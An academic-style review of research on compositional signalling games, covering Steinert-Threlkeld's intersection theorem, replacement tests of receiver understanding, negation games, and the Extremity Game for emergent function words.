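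Partee's requirement that an intersective adjective stand for the same property with every noun doesn't exclude these cases either. The 4 meets this requirement, since it stands for the same set of members in every number that begins with it. But our only reason to regard this set as a meaning is that it gives the correct intersection.

Steinert-Threlkeld calls these codes trivially compositional, and the emphasis should be on "trivially". The theorem sets an upper limit on what perfect codes in such games need but no lower limit, and a code can satisfy it without having any parts that a linguist would recognise as words.

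### All 24 codes pass

The four coloured shapes show how wide the category is. There are three ways to split them into two pairs:

| Split | One pair | The other pair |
|---|---|---|
| by colour | blue circle, blue square | red circle, red square |
| by shape | blue circle, red circle | blue square, red square |
| mixed | blue circle, red square | blue square, red circle |

In a perfect code with two positions and two possible symbols in each, every position makes one of these splits. The two positions must make different splits, because otherwise the two objects in each pair would have the same message. That leaves three choices for the first position and two for the second. Each position's two symbols can also be assigned to its pairs either way round, which multiplies these six combinations by four and gives the 24 perfect codes mentioned earlier.

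Only eight of them avoid the mixed split, but the theorem applies equally to all 24.

Barrett's game does not favour the eight codes over the other 16. Its senders learn separate signals instead of whole messages, but the situations have no colours or shapes, so by symmetry all 24 codes are still equally likely.

Barrett argues that the success of a language tells its speakers very little about which of its categories are real, though philosophers have often hoped to learn what kinds of thing exist from such categories. He imagines a population of Wookiees, from *Star Wars*, who use three signals to distinguish eight states of the world. They sort the states into blue and green, hot and cold, and odd and even, and their philosophers conclude that matter has three basic qualities. But the Wookiees could have evolved an equally successful language with categories that cut across all of these.

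The proportion of tidy codes falls quickly as the number of attributes grows. Three attributes with two values each make eight objects, and there are 8! = 40,320 ways to assign them the eight messages of three binary signals. All of these codes are intersective, but each attribute has its own position in only 3! × 2³ = 48 of them, or one in 840, compared with one in three with two attributes.

If agents end up with one word for each colour and one for each shape, the theorem therefore can't explain why. Something else must favour those words, such as the penalty and varied training in Mordatch and Abbeel's experiment, or a network that receives colour and shape as separate inputs.

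### Messages of different lengths

Steinert-Threlkeld points out that the theorem doesn't apply to some later games because they drop A3. In one of his own, the sender can choose whether to put an extra signal in front of a message. In another, by Barrett, Skyrms and Calvin Cochran, each of two senders can choose to send nothing, so a message may have one signal or two. The proof doesn't cover these games as they stand, because step 3 compares messages of the same length.

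We can easily make the messages the same length, however. In a code like the one Korbak and colleagues built around negation, *x* means "square" and *!x* means "circle". If we write a blank in front of the lone *x*, the messages become *_x* and *!x*, which both have two positions. The theorem doesn't require the sender to use every possible sequence, so it now applies. The blank means "square", *x* applies to both shapes, and *!*, which looked like a word for "not", is now an ordinary word for "circle". This works for any code with a longest message, since we can pad all the shorter ones with blanks.

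The earlier argument that no set of objects can be the meaning of *!* assumed that *x* means "square" wherever it occurs, since intersecting the set of squares with another set cannot yield a circle. The argument does not apply to the padded code, where *x* has a wider meaning and the blank carries the information that the object is a square.

Two conditions are needed to block this manoeuvre. First, silence must not count as a signal, because otherwise the blank can mean "square". Second, a word must mean the same on its own as it does in combination. Otherwise, *x* could mean "square" when it stands alone and apply to everything when it follows *!*, and *!x* would again be an intersection. If both conditions hold, *x* must also mean "square" in *!x*, so *!x* requires a rule other than intersection.

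These conditions are sensible for human languages, since a person who says "circle" hasn't also said a silent word for "not not". But silence can sometimes be informative. For example, linguists often treat the missing ending of "cat" as the mark of the singular. Steinert-Threlkeld's own classification also seems to depend on silent signals. He lists Mordatch and Abbeel's model among those with fixed-length messages, but its agents can stay silent at any time step, so their messages have a fixed length only if silence counts as a signal.

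So variable length allows negation only if we also make these assumptions about what the signals mean. We can't tell from the players' behaviour whether the assumptions are right, because the players send the same sounds and earn the same reward whether or not we write in the blanks.

### What the games reward

If players communicate perfectly under the three assumptions, their code always has an intersective description, but it may have others too. In the untidy code for the coloured shapes, we can also say that *c* means "circle" after *a* and "square" after *b*. On this description, *b* means "red" and also reverses the meaning of the shape word that follows, much as a negation would. Both descriptions fit everything the players do. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a network that uses a more complicated rule internally, but it does show that the network could have done just as well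 without one.

That is enough to explain much of what Korbak and colleagues complained about. When A1, A2 and A3 hold, the reward depends only on whether the receiver identifies the situation. Every code with a different message for each situation can earn the maximum reward, and every such code has an intersective reading. Players who invented a word for "not" would earn the same reward as players with only a list of labels, so learning from reward does not favour inventing the word.

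More training or a larger network won't change this, since the proof makes no assumption about how the players learn. A richer world won't either, as long as the possible situations stay fixed, because X can be any set. To get agents to develop something like "not" or "biggest", a designer has to change the game so that such a word gives them an advantage, for example by changing the objects the target is compared with. LaCroix also concludes that new learning rules won't be enough and that the game needs a different structure. His argument starts from the receiver, who in Barrett's game has a separate urn for every pair of signals and so learns each pair as a whole.

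## Whether the receiver understands the parts of a message

The receiver in Barrett's game has a separate urn for every pair of signals, so nothing it learns from one message affects its response to another. In the tidy code for the coloured shapes, *a* means blue, *b* red, *c* circle and *d* square. If we replaced the four messages with four unrelated noises, the receiver would learn in exactly the same way. The linguist Michael Franke therefore objected that we have no reason to think the parts are "independently meaningful to the agents" (quoted by Freeborn).

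Steinert-Threlkeld's theorem doesn't answer this objection. It defines the signals' meanings by the sender's behaviour alone, so a code can be intersective even if the receiver has only memorised a list. LaCroix turned the objection into a formal argument about information.

### How much a signal tells the receiver

LaCroix uses a measure that Skyrms proposed. The information that a signal carries about a state of the world is

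log₂ [P(state | signal) / P(state)]

Before any signal arrives, each of the four objects has a probability of 1/4. The signal *a* raises the probability of the blue circle and the blue square to 1/2 each, so it carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit about each of them. The probability of each red object falls to zero, so the logarithm is −∞, which means that *a* rules the object out.

| Signal | blue circle | blue square | red circle | red square |
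|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 1 | −∞ | −∞ |
| *c* | 1 | −∞ | 1 | −∞ |
| *ac* | 2 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |

The last row is the sum of the other two. Adding them has the same effect as intersection, because a single −∞ excludes an object. The total information in a signal is the average of its row, weighted by the objects' probabilities after the signal arrives. This is 1 bit for *a* and 2 bits for *ac*, the maximum for four equally likely objects.

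These figures describe the sender. To describe the receiver, LaCroix replaces states with acts and measures how much a message changes the probability of the receiver choosing each act. With a perfect code, every whole message again carries 2 bits. The difference between sender and receiver appears only when part of a message changes.

### Replacing the word for "red"

Suppose the sender stops using *b* for red and uses a new signal, *k*, instead. Freeborn's example is a speaker who starts saying "rouge" for "red" to someone who knows no French. The sender's code is as good as before, because *k* goes with exactly the same objects as *b* did. But the receiver has no urn for *kc* or *kd*. LaCroix assumes the receiver starts a new urn for each, with one ball for every act, so it picks the right object a quarter of the time, which is no better than chance, and the new messages carry no information.

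A receiver that understood *c* would do better. It could infer that *kc* refers to a circle, although not which one, and so gain 1 bit of information. It couldn't work out the colour by elimination, because it already has a word for each colour.

| Message | Object | Bits for the standard receiver | Bits for a receiver that understands parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ac* | blue circle | 2 | 2 |
| *ad* | blue square | 2 | 2 |
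| *kc* | red circle | 0 | 1 |
| *kd* | red square | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 1 | 1.5 |

Replacing the signal should therefore lose the receiver half a bit on average, but the standard receiver loses a whole bit. When Freeborn simulated the standard game and replaced the signal at turn 50,000, the receiver lost almost one bit. The standard receiver's success rate would fall from 100 per cent to 62.5 per cent, while a receiver that understood the parts would fall only to 75 per cent.

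LaCroix concludes that the messages are compositional for the sender but not for the receiver. The same problem arises if the players add a word for a new object instead of replacing an old one. Someone who knows "the book" but not "put down" can still tell that "put down the book" has something to do with the book, while the standard receiver can't. Freeborn points out that people seem to have no such difficulty. In experiments with invented codes, they use the parts of messages to work out what new combinations mean.

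The test doesn't show whether the parts correspond to anything like English words. In the untidy code, *d* applies to blue squares and red circles. If *k* replaces *b*, a receiver that has learned *d* can still narrow *kd* down to those two objects, and it also loses only half a bit. All 24 perfect codes for the four objects give the same result, so the test measures whether the receiver has learned separate signals, however odd their meanings.

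### A receiver that learns each signal separately

Freeborn's simpler repair, which he calls the minimalist receiver, replaces the four urns for pairs with four urns for single signals. When the receiver correctly answers *ac* with the blue circle, it adds a blue-circle ball to the *a* urn and another to the *c* urn.

This creates a problem with choosing. After long play with a settled code, the *a* urn holds roughly equal numbers of balls for the blue circle and the blue square, say 1,000 of each. The *c* urn holds about 1,000 each for the blue circle and the red circle. When *ac* arrives, the receiver pools the two urns:

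- blue circle: 2,000 balls, or 1/2 of the total
- blue square: 1,000 balls, or 1/4
- red circle: 1,000 balls, or 1/4
- red square: none

The right object has the most balls because it is the only one with balls in both urns. But a receiver that chooses in proportion to the number of balls picks it only half the time. Further practice doesn't help because every urn keeps filling in the same proportions.

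Freeborn's solution is a choice rule that exaggerates the leader's advantage. He uses the softmax function, which gives option *j* the probability

exp(xⱼ / T) / Σ exp(xᵢ / T)

Here x is an option's share of the balls, and T, the temperature, controls how sharp the choice is. With the shares above and a temperature of 0.05, the receiver picks the blue circle almost 99 per cent of the time. With this kind of rule, Freeborn's players reach a perfect code, and the receiver loses almost exactly half a bit when a signal is replaced. If *kc* arrives, the *k* urn doesn't help, but the *c* urn still favours the two circles equally.

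Freeborn answers the objection that softmax is an artificial addition by arguing that choosing in proportion to past reward is also a choice rule, and that modellers have no special reason to prefer it. He expects any rule that widens the gap between the best and second-best acts to give similar results. I find this convincing, since the receiver has already learned to favour one act and the rule only has to make it choose that act.

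### A receiver that learns parts and wholes

The generalist receiver, Freeborn's other repair, keeps records for individual signals as well as whole messages. After a success with *ac*, it reinforces the blue circle as a response to *a*, to *c* and to *ac*. It also records how often each signal and each pair occurs. It chooses an act using the record for the whole message, as the standard receiver does, so it reaches a perfect code equally often and needs no softmax, but it uses more memory.

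Learning about the parts is not enough to pass the replacement test, however. The generalist has no record for *kc*, and Freeborn compares two ways of starting one. If it gives every act one ball, it ignores what it knows about *c* and loses almost a full bit, like the standard receiver. To keep that knowledge, it has to assume that the new signal is independent of the signals and acts it already knows. It then starts with

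P(act | *k* and *c*) = P(act | *c*)

and loses only about half a bit.

The independence assumption also had a drawback in Freeborn's simulations, because the receiver that kept its partial knowledge took longer to recover fully. If the record for *kc* starts with thousands of balls taken from the record for *c*, each new success changes the proportions much less than it would in a record that starts with four balls. Freeborn attributes this to urn learning and doesn't expect it with every learning rule.

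Brinkhorst (2014), in *On Evolution of Compositionality*, had already tried similar versions of both repairs. One of her receivers reads a message signal by signal, and when the whole message succeeds, its opening also gets partial credit. A receiver that receives only the first signal can then do better than chance. Giving half credit to openings reduced the average payoff from 0.991 to 0.936 in a game with four situations and two signals. The receiver still learned nothing about later signals on their own, and the codes weren't compositional, because a signal's meaning could depend on what came before it.

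Brinkhorst had more success with neural networks that used softmax and received each situation as a list of properties. She tested them by withholding some situations during training, so both the sender and the receiver had to generalise. With three properties, three signals and one of the eight situations withheld, 95 per cent of the pairs that had mastered the training set could also communicate about the missing one. The figure was 80 per cent when two situations with no property values in common were withheld, but only 22 per cent when the two differed in a single property. Adding a fourth signal reduced the 95 per cent to 33 per cent. With more signals than they needed, the networks were under less pressure to use them systematically.

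### Spill-over learning

Franke's own fix, which came before Freeborn's, changes how reward spreads. *Minimal Requirements for Productive Compositional Signaling* (Brochhagen, 2015) explains the method. Two situations count as similar if they share a part, and so do two messages. Similarity is 1 for identical items, *s* (between 0 and 1) for items that share a part, and 0 for unrelated items. When a message succeeds in a situation, other pairings of a situation with a message also receive a share of the reward. Each pairing's share is the similarity of its situation to the successful one, multiplied by the similarity of its message to the successful one.

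Suppose that the players sometimes need to communicate only "blue", for which they use *a*, and sometimes only "circle", for which they use *c*. One success with each has these effects on what the sender might say for a blue circle:

- *a* gains *s*, because the situations are similar and the message is the same
- *c* gains *s* for the same reason
- *ac* gains *s*² from each success, or 2*s*² in total

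Among the two-signal messages, *ac* therefore gains the most, even though nobody has used it yet. But if *s* is below 1/2, the single signals gain more, and the sender will tend to say just *a* or just *c* for a blue circle. To counter this, Franke added lateral inhibition, under which a successful pairing weakens its competitors. Each time *a* succeeds for "blue", it becomes less likely as a name for the blue circle, while *ac* is unaffected. Even with this change, Brochhagen reports, the players reached a compositional code at most half the time.

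Brochhagen's main criticism is that spill-over works only between items that share a part. Learning how to combine "red" and "car" does not help the players with "orange bike", although both phrases have the same structure. In his own variant, a success also strengthens other pairings with the same structure. He gave the players three ready-made names for simple situations and let them play a million rounds. Without spill-over, 16 of 100 runs ended in a compositional code, compared with 58 at the strongest setting he reports. When the players began with two simple names and no example of a complex message, 86 of 100 runs reached a workable code of any kind without spill-over, but only 2 did at the strongest setting.

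LaCroix and Freeborn disagree about whether Franke's receivers pass the replacement test. LaCroix says they lose the information in any message that contains a new signal. Freeborn lists a 2016 paper by Franke among the models that fail, but says that in the 2014 version the familiar part of the message still contributes. The answer probably depends on when the new message becomes available. If *kc* was a possible message all along, reward from successes with *c* has already spilled over to it. If the modeller adds it after the players have settled on a code, it has no accumulated reward, so the receiver has no basis for interpreting it until more reward arrives.

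Freeborn also objects that the modeller has to specify in advance which things count as similar for Franke's agents, and that this accounts for much of the model's result.

### Whether the design contains the solution

The same complaint applies to Freeborn's receivers. A minimalist receiver can learn only from the separate signals, so it is unsurprising that it learns about them. Freeborn replies that his receivers are more general learners than the standard one. He says they have no built-in preference for conjunction and could also learn other logical operations, including exclusive "or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

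This is right about the generalist, which can always fall back on whole messages, but it can't be right about the minimalist as he describes it. Suppose there are two objects, a circle and a square, and each message is "not" or a neutral word, "yes", followed by "circle" or "square". The circle is then "yes circle" or "not square", and the square is "yes square" or "not circle". Each of the four words has a lead, which is the number of circle balls in its urn minus the number of square balls.

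1. To answer "yes circle" and "not square" correctly, the receiver needs the leads of "yes" and "circle" to add up to more than zero, and likewise those of "not" and "square". So all four leads together must be above zero.
2. To answer "yes square" and "not circle" correctly, it needs the leads of "yes" and "square" to add up to less than zero, and likewise those of "not" and "circle". So all four leads together must be below zero.

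No set of urns meets both conditions, and a sharper choice rule can't help because the right act isn't the most likely one. The standard receiver could easily learn this language as four separate messages. So the minimalist receiver understands the parts of a message but can't learn codes in which one part reverses the effect of another. A network with an intermediate layer between signals and acts could learn the language, and Freeborn suggests such networks for more complicated messages.

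Another objection is that the receiver's act still depends on the whole message. Freeborn accepts this but denies that it matters, because any successful receiver has to use both signals to pick one object out of four. For Freeborn, what matters is how the receiver gets from the signals to the act. This seems a good answer for the minimalist, which has no record of *ac* as a unit. It is less satisfying for the generalist, which in ordinary play chooses from its record of the whole message and uses its knowledge of the parts only when it receives something unfamiliar.

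Neither repair explains why receivers would come to learn in this way. In a game where the signals never change, a receiver that understands parts does no better than one that has memorised every message. The minimalist receiver might have an advantage in larger games because it needs less memory. With 25 colours and 25 shapes, it needs 50 urns, while the standard receiver needs 625. But nothing in Freeborn's simulations rewards using less memory.

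### Whether syntax is enough

LaCroix draws a much broader conclusion from the replacement test, that arranging signals into sequences can't produce compositionality by itself. He thinks new learning rules won't help because the argument depends only on how the players behave once they have a working code, so how they learned it shouldn't matter. He prefers games with an extra layer of agents who direct the basic senders and receivers.

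Freeborn, who was answering a draft of the argument that LaCroix circulated in 2022, agrees that the standard receiver doesn't understand the parts. But he attributes the difficulties to restricting the receiver to whole messages, and says they "do not arise from the inherent structure of the game".

Freeborn has the better case on this point. When the replacement happens, the players' behaviour includes a response to every message in the code, but *kc* isn't yet one of those messages. To say how the receiver will respond to it, LaCroix has to assume that the learner starts a fresh urn with one ball for each act. The minimalist receiver faces the same objects, signals and rewards but doesn't start a fresh urn for the pair, so LaCroix's argument fails for it.

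LaCroix is still right that the sender's code reveals little about the receiver. If researchers find one signal for each colour and one for each shape, they have learned how the sender uses the signals. To find out whether the receiver understands them, they need to change or recombine the signals and see how the receiver responds.

### Understanding without function words

Even with these repairs, the players combine meanings only by intersection. Freeborn's game meets all three of Steinert-Threlkeld's assumptions, so the theorem applies to every perfect code in it. Freeborn acknowledges that some authors, including Franke, regard conjunction as a rather trivial kind of compositionality, but for simplicity he counts it as compositionality.

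The replacement test works best for intersective codes. Suppose a receiver hears an unknown word followed by "circle", and thinks the unknown word is equally likely to mean "not" or to add emphasis. Two of the four objects are circles, so the probability of a circle was one half before the message, and it is still one half afterwards. The receiver has learned nothing, although it understands "circle". Freeborn mentions this kind of case in a note and adds that the balance has to be exact, since the message would carry some information if the receiver thought either meaning even slightly more likely. But a receiver that knows about negation could lose much more than half a bit and still understand all the familiar parts.

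The generalist's independence assumption has the opposite effect. When it first hears "not circle", it treats "not" as an unknown word that doesn't change what "circle" contributes, so it chooses a circle. It can learn the right response to that phrase from later rewards, but it will make the same mistake when it first hears "not square".

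## Games that require negation, context or comparison

Several researchers have designed games in which players would benefit from an operation that works on any word, like "not". In most of these games, the designer also gives the players some version of the operation, so it is unclear how much they had left to learn.

### A sign that reverses a word

Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. If they also needed to tell one another that no leopard is around, they could invent a new call or put a sign for "no" in front of the leopard call. *Compositional Signaling in a Complex World* (Steinert-Threlkeld, 2016) turns the second option into a game. Every situation has an opposite, and the players have only half as many ordinary signals as situations. They also have one extra sign, which the sender can put in front of any ordinary signal.

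Steinert-Threlkeld (2017), in *Communication and Computation*, his dissertation, describes how the players use the sign. When no leopard is around, the sender may draw the special sign from its urn for that situation. It then goes to the urn for the opposite situation, draws an ordinary signal there, and sends the sign followed by the signal. The receiver draws an act from its urn for the ordinary signal and performs the opposite act. If f maps each situation and each act to its opposite, the two rules are

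P(sign + m | f(s)) ∝ P(m | s)
P(f(a) | sign + m) = P(a | m)

After a success, both players reinforce the balls they drew. A success with "no leopard" therefore also strengthens the plain word for "leopard".

Messages in this game have one signal or two, so assumption A3, that all messages have the same length, does not hold. The receiver uses the same urn for "leopard" whether or not the sign comes first. The word keeps its meaning and the sign operates on it, so this is non-intersective composition. We could still pad the short messages with blanks and describe the code as intersective, but that description would leave out how the receiver works.

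Steinert-Threlkeld compared these players with others who had a separate signal for every situation. He ran each game 100 times, with 10,000 plays per run, and measured how often the players succeeded at the end:

| Situations | Separate signals | Half as many signals, plus the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.914 | 0.851 |
| 6 | 0.863 | 0.816 |
| 8 | 0.819 | 0.786 |
| 10 | 0.758 | 0.746 |
| 12 | 0.699 | 0.706 |
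| 14 | 0.617 | 0.661 |
| 16 | 0.506 | 0.605 |

With up to eight situations, the players with the sign did significantly worse. With ten or twelve there was no significant difference, and from fourteen on they did significantly better. The sign can hurt performance because the sender must settle which of each pair of opposites gets the plain word. Presumably this matters less as the number of separate signals to learn grows.

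Steinert-Threlkeld concludes that compositional signals help simple learners in a complex world. The result supports this, but the players with the negation sign also knew from the first play which situations were opposites, information the other players had no use for. Part of the advantage may come from this initial knowledge.

The operation is also weaker than negation in logic. Steinert-Threlkeld requires only that every situation has an opposite, that no situation is its own opposite, and that different situations have different opposites. A sign meaning "the season after" would meet all three conditions. Players with words for spring and autumn could use it to name summer and winter. As he points out in a note, classical negation would also require that two negations cancel out, and the players can't send the negation sign twice in a row. The game has a sign for a fixed operation on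 situations, and negation is one such operation.

### Learning what the sign does

In a second version of the game, the receiver has to learn what the sign means. The players begin with a perfect code for half the situations, say the presence of each predator. When the receiver hears the sign followed by "leopard", it chooses one of three ways to interpret the sign:

- ignore it and respond to "leopard"
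- treat it as a word of its own, with one fixed response whatever follows
- perform the opposite of the response to "leopard"

Steinert-Threlkeld proved that urn learners settle on the third option with probability 1 if the fixed response in the second option suits one of the situations that already have names. The sender uses the sign only for the other half of the situations, so the receiver always chooses the wrong act if it ignores the sign or gives the fixed response. Only the third option earns a reward, so the receiver never reinforces the other two.

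Learning was fast in simulations that met this condition. After 1,000 plays, the receiver chose negation with a probability above 0.99, whatever the number of situations. Steinert-Threlkeld also tried a fixed response that was sometimes right because it suited one of the unnamed situations, such as "no leopard". The proof doesn't cover this case, and the average probability of choosing negation was lower, between 0.67 and 0.92.

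The published article concludes that learning the meaning of a function word "presents no difficulty" once the players know the ordinary words. That is true for these players, but they were choosing from a list of three that already included the operation. It is harder to explain how a learner could come to have the operation at all.

Todd, Steinert-Threlkeld and Potts (2020), in *Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents*, removed another of the built-in advantages. ("Roth-Erev" is the technical name for urn learning.) In their first game, no signal is reserved for negation at the start, so each player has to choose one as its negation sign. A receiver that hears two signals checks whether either is its own negation sign. If one is, the receiver reverses its response to the other, and otherwise it responds to one of the two at random. The players belong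 to groups of two or five, in which everyone talks to everyone else and acts as both sender and receiver.

With eight or sixteen situations, groups of urn learners reached average success rates between 0.84 and 0.94, and groups of neural networks between 0.76 and 0.87. These are each group's best scores during training. Players who never negated would succeed about half the time, so nearly all of these groups must have learned some signal for negation.

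In a second game, which combines the two kinds of learning, the players choose both the sign and its meaning from the same three options as before. This game was harder, and five neural networks with sixteen situations had an average success rate of only 0.567. With nine signals and no negation, they could in principle have named nine of the sixteen situations, a success rate of 0.563, so the average is no evidence of negation. However, the best of the ten runs reached 0.838, which is impossible without negation.

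Todd and colleagues say that their players can innately perform the operation but have to learn which signal stands for it. The grammar is also fixed in advance. A sender uses two signals only when it has chosen to negate, so the length of a message indicates that one of its signals is an operator.

*On the Origin of Negation* (Sbardolini, 2022) draws on the 2016 article to argue that negation in human languages is an indirect adaptation. The simulations support one part of any such argument by showing that learners who have negation will find a use for it when there is enough to talk about.

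### Contexts that call for one attribute

Barrett, Skyrms and Cochran (2018), in *Hierarchical Models for the Evolution of Compositional Language*, give players a reason to use one signal on some occasions and two on others. Each situation has a black or white dog or cat, and a context that determines whether the receiver needs to know the colour, the animal or both.

The game has two basic senders, each with the signals 0 and 1. An executive sender sees the context and decides which of them should speak. An executive receiver sees who spoke and decides whether the answer should be a colour, an animal or both, while a basic receiver interprets the signals. These players could be separate individuals or parts of one brain. All of them learn with urns.

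In the first of three versions, one basic sender sees only the colour and the other only the animal. The players earn a reward if the answer is right and nobody sent an unnecessary signal. In the second version, both senders see the whole animal, so they have to work out who will report which attribute. The players now earn a reward only if the answer is right and the senders send two signals exactly when the context calls for both attributes. The third version drops the efficiency requirement, so any right answer earns a reward, but the players lose balls from their urns for every signal.

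| Version | Average success, 1 million plays | Average success, 100 million plays | Runs with a nearly perfect code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles | 0.974 | 0.998 | 97% |
| No fixed roles | 0.907 | 0.948 | 74% |
| No fixed roles, costly signals | 0.985 | 0.994 | 98% |

The results of the third version depend heavily on the cost per signal. The figures in the table are for a cost of 0.5, with rewards of 1.5 when the context calls for one attribute and 2 when it calls for both. When Barrett and colleagues lowered the cost to 0.3, only 61 per cent of runs reached a nearly perfect code, and at 0.1 only 26 per cent did.

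Unlike Barrett's earlier game, these games favour tidy categories over odd mixtures. A sender may have to report the colour alone, so a code without words for colours can't succeed in every context. The contexts determine which categories the players need.

But the signals in a successful code still combine by intersection. The signals for "black" and "dog" each apply to a fixed set of animals, and together they apply to black dogs.

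About 11 per cent of runs in the second version ended differently. One sender reported the colour, while the second sender used one signal for white dogs and black cats and another for black dogs and white cats. These players always succeeded when the context required the colour or both attributes. When it required only the animal, they had to guess, so their overall success rate was 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3, or about 83 per cent.

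Barrett and colleagues find these runs especially interesting because the second sender's signals are useless alone but useful in combination, which reminds them of the English word "only". But a signal can be useless alone without changing the meaning of the signal next to it. Composition here isn't a simple conjunction of colour and animal, as they say, but it is still an intersection, because the black dog is the one kind of animal that is both black and in the set of black dogs and white cats. "Only" doesn't work by intersection, because no single property would give the right meaning for both "only child" and "only decaf".

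### Logical operators from simpler ones

Another approach is to let players build a complex operation from simpler ones. Barrett and Skyrms (2017), in *Self-assembling Games*, study how simple games might combine into larger ones, and how players might reuse a rule from one game in another, a process they call template transfer. LaCroix (2019), in *Using Logic to Evolve More Logic*, applies the first idea to the logical operator NAND ("not both"), which gives "false" when both inputs are true and "true" otherwise. NAND is a good test case because every other truth-functional operator, including "not", "and" and "or", can be defined from it.

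Players can learn NAND directly. Two senders each see one truth value and send a signal, and the receiver has to answer "true" or "false". After a million plays, the average success rate over the run was 0.905. About a quarter of the runs got stuck with a receiver that always answered "true", which is right in three cases out of four.

LaCroix's idea is to split the table for NAND into two halves:

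| First input | Second input | Answer | Operation on the second input |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | true | always "true" |
| false | true | true | always "true" |
| true | false | true | negation |
| true | true | false | negation |

NAND returns "true" if the first input is false, and the opposite of the second input if the first is true. The only four operations on a single truth value are to keep it, reverse it, always return "true" and always return "false". Every two-input operator applies one of these to the second input when the first is true and one when the first is false, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 possible operators.

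In one version, the receiver starts with the four simple operations. It uses the first sender's signal to choose an operation and applies it to the second sender's signal, whose meaning is fixed. This raised the average success rate to 0.944, and only 8 per cent of runs got stuck. The first sender's signal for "true" comes to mean that the receiver should reverse what the second sender reports, so one signal acts on another, which is non-intersective composition. However, LaCroix supplied the list of operations and decided which sender's signal would choose among them. The receiver's task is much like that of the receiver that had to choose among three meanings for Steinert-Threlkeld's sign.

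LaCroix defends the assumption that players could already know the simple operations by showing that these operations are easy to learn. In a separate game for negation, a sender sees a truth value and the receiver earns a reward for giving the opposite one. Nearly every run succeeded. But as LaCroix notes, this is the ordinary two-signal game with the names of the acts exchanged. The players learn which act goes with which situation, and no signal in the game means "not". This is much simpler than learning an operation that a receiver can select and apply to another signal.

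The version with the highest score seems to avoid this assumption, since the players learn the parts and the combination together. Their average score was 0.972, and only 4 per cent of runs got stuck. LaCroix adapted this version from the game about dogs and cats. One sender reports whether the operation is "always true" or "negation", the other reports whether the input is "true" or "false", and the context determines which facts matter. The receiver names the facts and, in the basic version, automatically knows the right output for each combination.

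"Negation" is therefore an attribute value in this game, just as "black" was in the other one. A message such as "negation, true" picks out a situation by intersection, and no signal has to reverse anything. LaCroix also tried a version in which the receiver had to learn the outputs. It learned the right answer for each of the four combinations of operation and input, which it could do with a simple list. Average success in this and two other less generous versions was still between 0.93 and 0.95. The players combined skills well, but the high success rates don't show that they developed a word for "not".

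Template transfer also has limits. LaCroix reports that when Barrett and Skyrms's players adapted NAND to a new task, half of the runs had success rates above 95 per cent after 100,000 plays, compared with 35 per cent of his own runs when players learned NAND from scratch. But players who only relabel the inputs can't turn NAND into "and", because NAND is true for three of the four input combinations, while "and" is true for only one.

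### Rules that cover a class of phrases

None of these learners detects that two phrases have the same structure. Brochhagen's variant of spill-over learning is meant to give learners that ability. His learning rule records whether one item is the left part of another, the right part, or the same item. It then groups items that stand in the same relations into one class, and uses these classes to determine which pairings should share a reward.

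The effect of the extra rewards depended heavily on what the players started with. In one condition, they began with a name for one simple situation and a phrase that contained that name. The number of runs that ended in a compositional code rose from 9 of 100 without the rewards to 39 at the strongest setting, but the number with a workable code of any kind fell from 81 to 51. When players began with two simple names and no phrase, the rewards didn't help, with 4 compositional codes without them and 2 with them. A bias towards existing patterns seems to help only if players already have a pattern to extend.

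The classes are too broad for the players to learn a general rule for "not". The simulations put all complex situations in a single class and all complex messages in another. A success with one phrase therefore strengthens every pairing of a complex situation with a complex message, including the wrong ones. The players can learn from this to use phrases for complex situations, but they can't learn which operation the phrases have in common.

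Brochhagen counts a code as compositional if the phrase for a complex situation contains the word for one of its parts. This criterion doesn't distinguish intersection from other rules, and the game doesn't require any rule other than intersection. He acknowledges that the model assumes situations already have parts. The study is best read as a model of how learners extend a pattern, and any account of function words will also need such a model.

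### The Extremity Game

Steinert-Threlkeld's Extremity Game is the most direct attempt to produce function words. Messages still have a fixed length and the receiver still has to identify the target, but the game drops A1, the assumption that the players always communicate about the same set of situations.

Each round begins with a new context, a set of objects such as circles that differ in size and lightness. Every object has the highest or lowest value in the context on at least one of these dimensions. One object is the target. The sender sees the context and the target and sends a message. The receiver sees the context and the message and picks an object. Both earn a reward if the receiver picks the target.

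For example, take these four circles:

| Circle | Size | Lightness | Stands out as |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | smallest |
| B | 9 | 4 | largest |
| C | 4 | 1 | darkest |
| D | 6 | 9 | lightest |

If B is the target, a sender could convey "size, most". In another round, a circle of the same size might be the smallest, and the sender would have to convey "size, least". So "largest", like "biggest" in "biggest apple", can't stand for a fixed set of objects.

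Steinert-Threlkeld modelled the messages on his analysis of "biggest", in which "-est" operates on a scale. The first signal comes from a set with one signal for each dimension, and the second from a set of two, intended for the two ends of a scale. For size, the meaning of "-est" amounts to this condition:

x is the target if x is in the context and size(x) ≥ size(x′) for every x′ in the context

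Replacing ≥ with ≤ gives the meaning of "least". The signals themselves start without meanings, as in other signalling games.

The players are neural networks that learn by REINFORCE. Steinert-Threlkeld tried two kinds of receiver. The basic receiver takes in the whole context and both signals at once. The attentional receiver uses the first signal to choose a dimension, such as the size of the circles, and discards all information about the others. It then uses the second signal to choose an object. Steinert-Threlkeld justifies this design by comparing it with human vision, in which differences in features such as colour readily attract attention.

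He ran ten trials with each receiver for one, two and three dimensions, and trained the players for longer when there were more dimensions. He then tested them on 5,000 new games. The table gives the average success rate, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Dimensions | Basic receiver | Attentional receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.975 (0.006) | 0.959 (0.005) |
| 2 | 0.985 (0.003) | 0.964 (0.005) |
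| 3 | 0.731 (0.062) | 0.697 (0.144) |

Both receivers did well with one or two dimensions and much worse with three. Many three-dimensional trials with attention ended near 88 per cent, while others got stuck with very poor codes. Attention did not improve average success, but it changed the codes.

With the attentional receiver, Steinert-Threlkeld found what he was looking for. In his example, from a trial with three dimensions, the first signal reliably indicates the dimension and the second indicates whether the target is at the top or bottom of it. He therefore interprets the first signals as content words and the second as function words.

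With the basic receiver, neither signal worked like this. The messages for the two ends of the same dimension always differed in both positions. The right-hand column below gives one possible code of this kind for two dimensions:

| Target | Code with content and function words | Code of the kind the basic receiver used |
|---|---|---|
| smallest | *ac* | *ac* |
| largest | *ad* | *bd* |
| darkest | *bc* | *ad* |
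| lightest | *bd* | *bc* |

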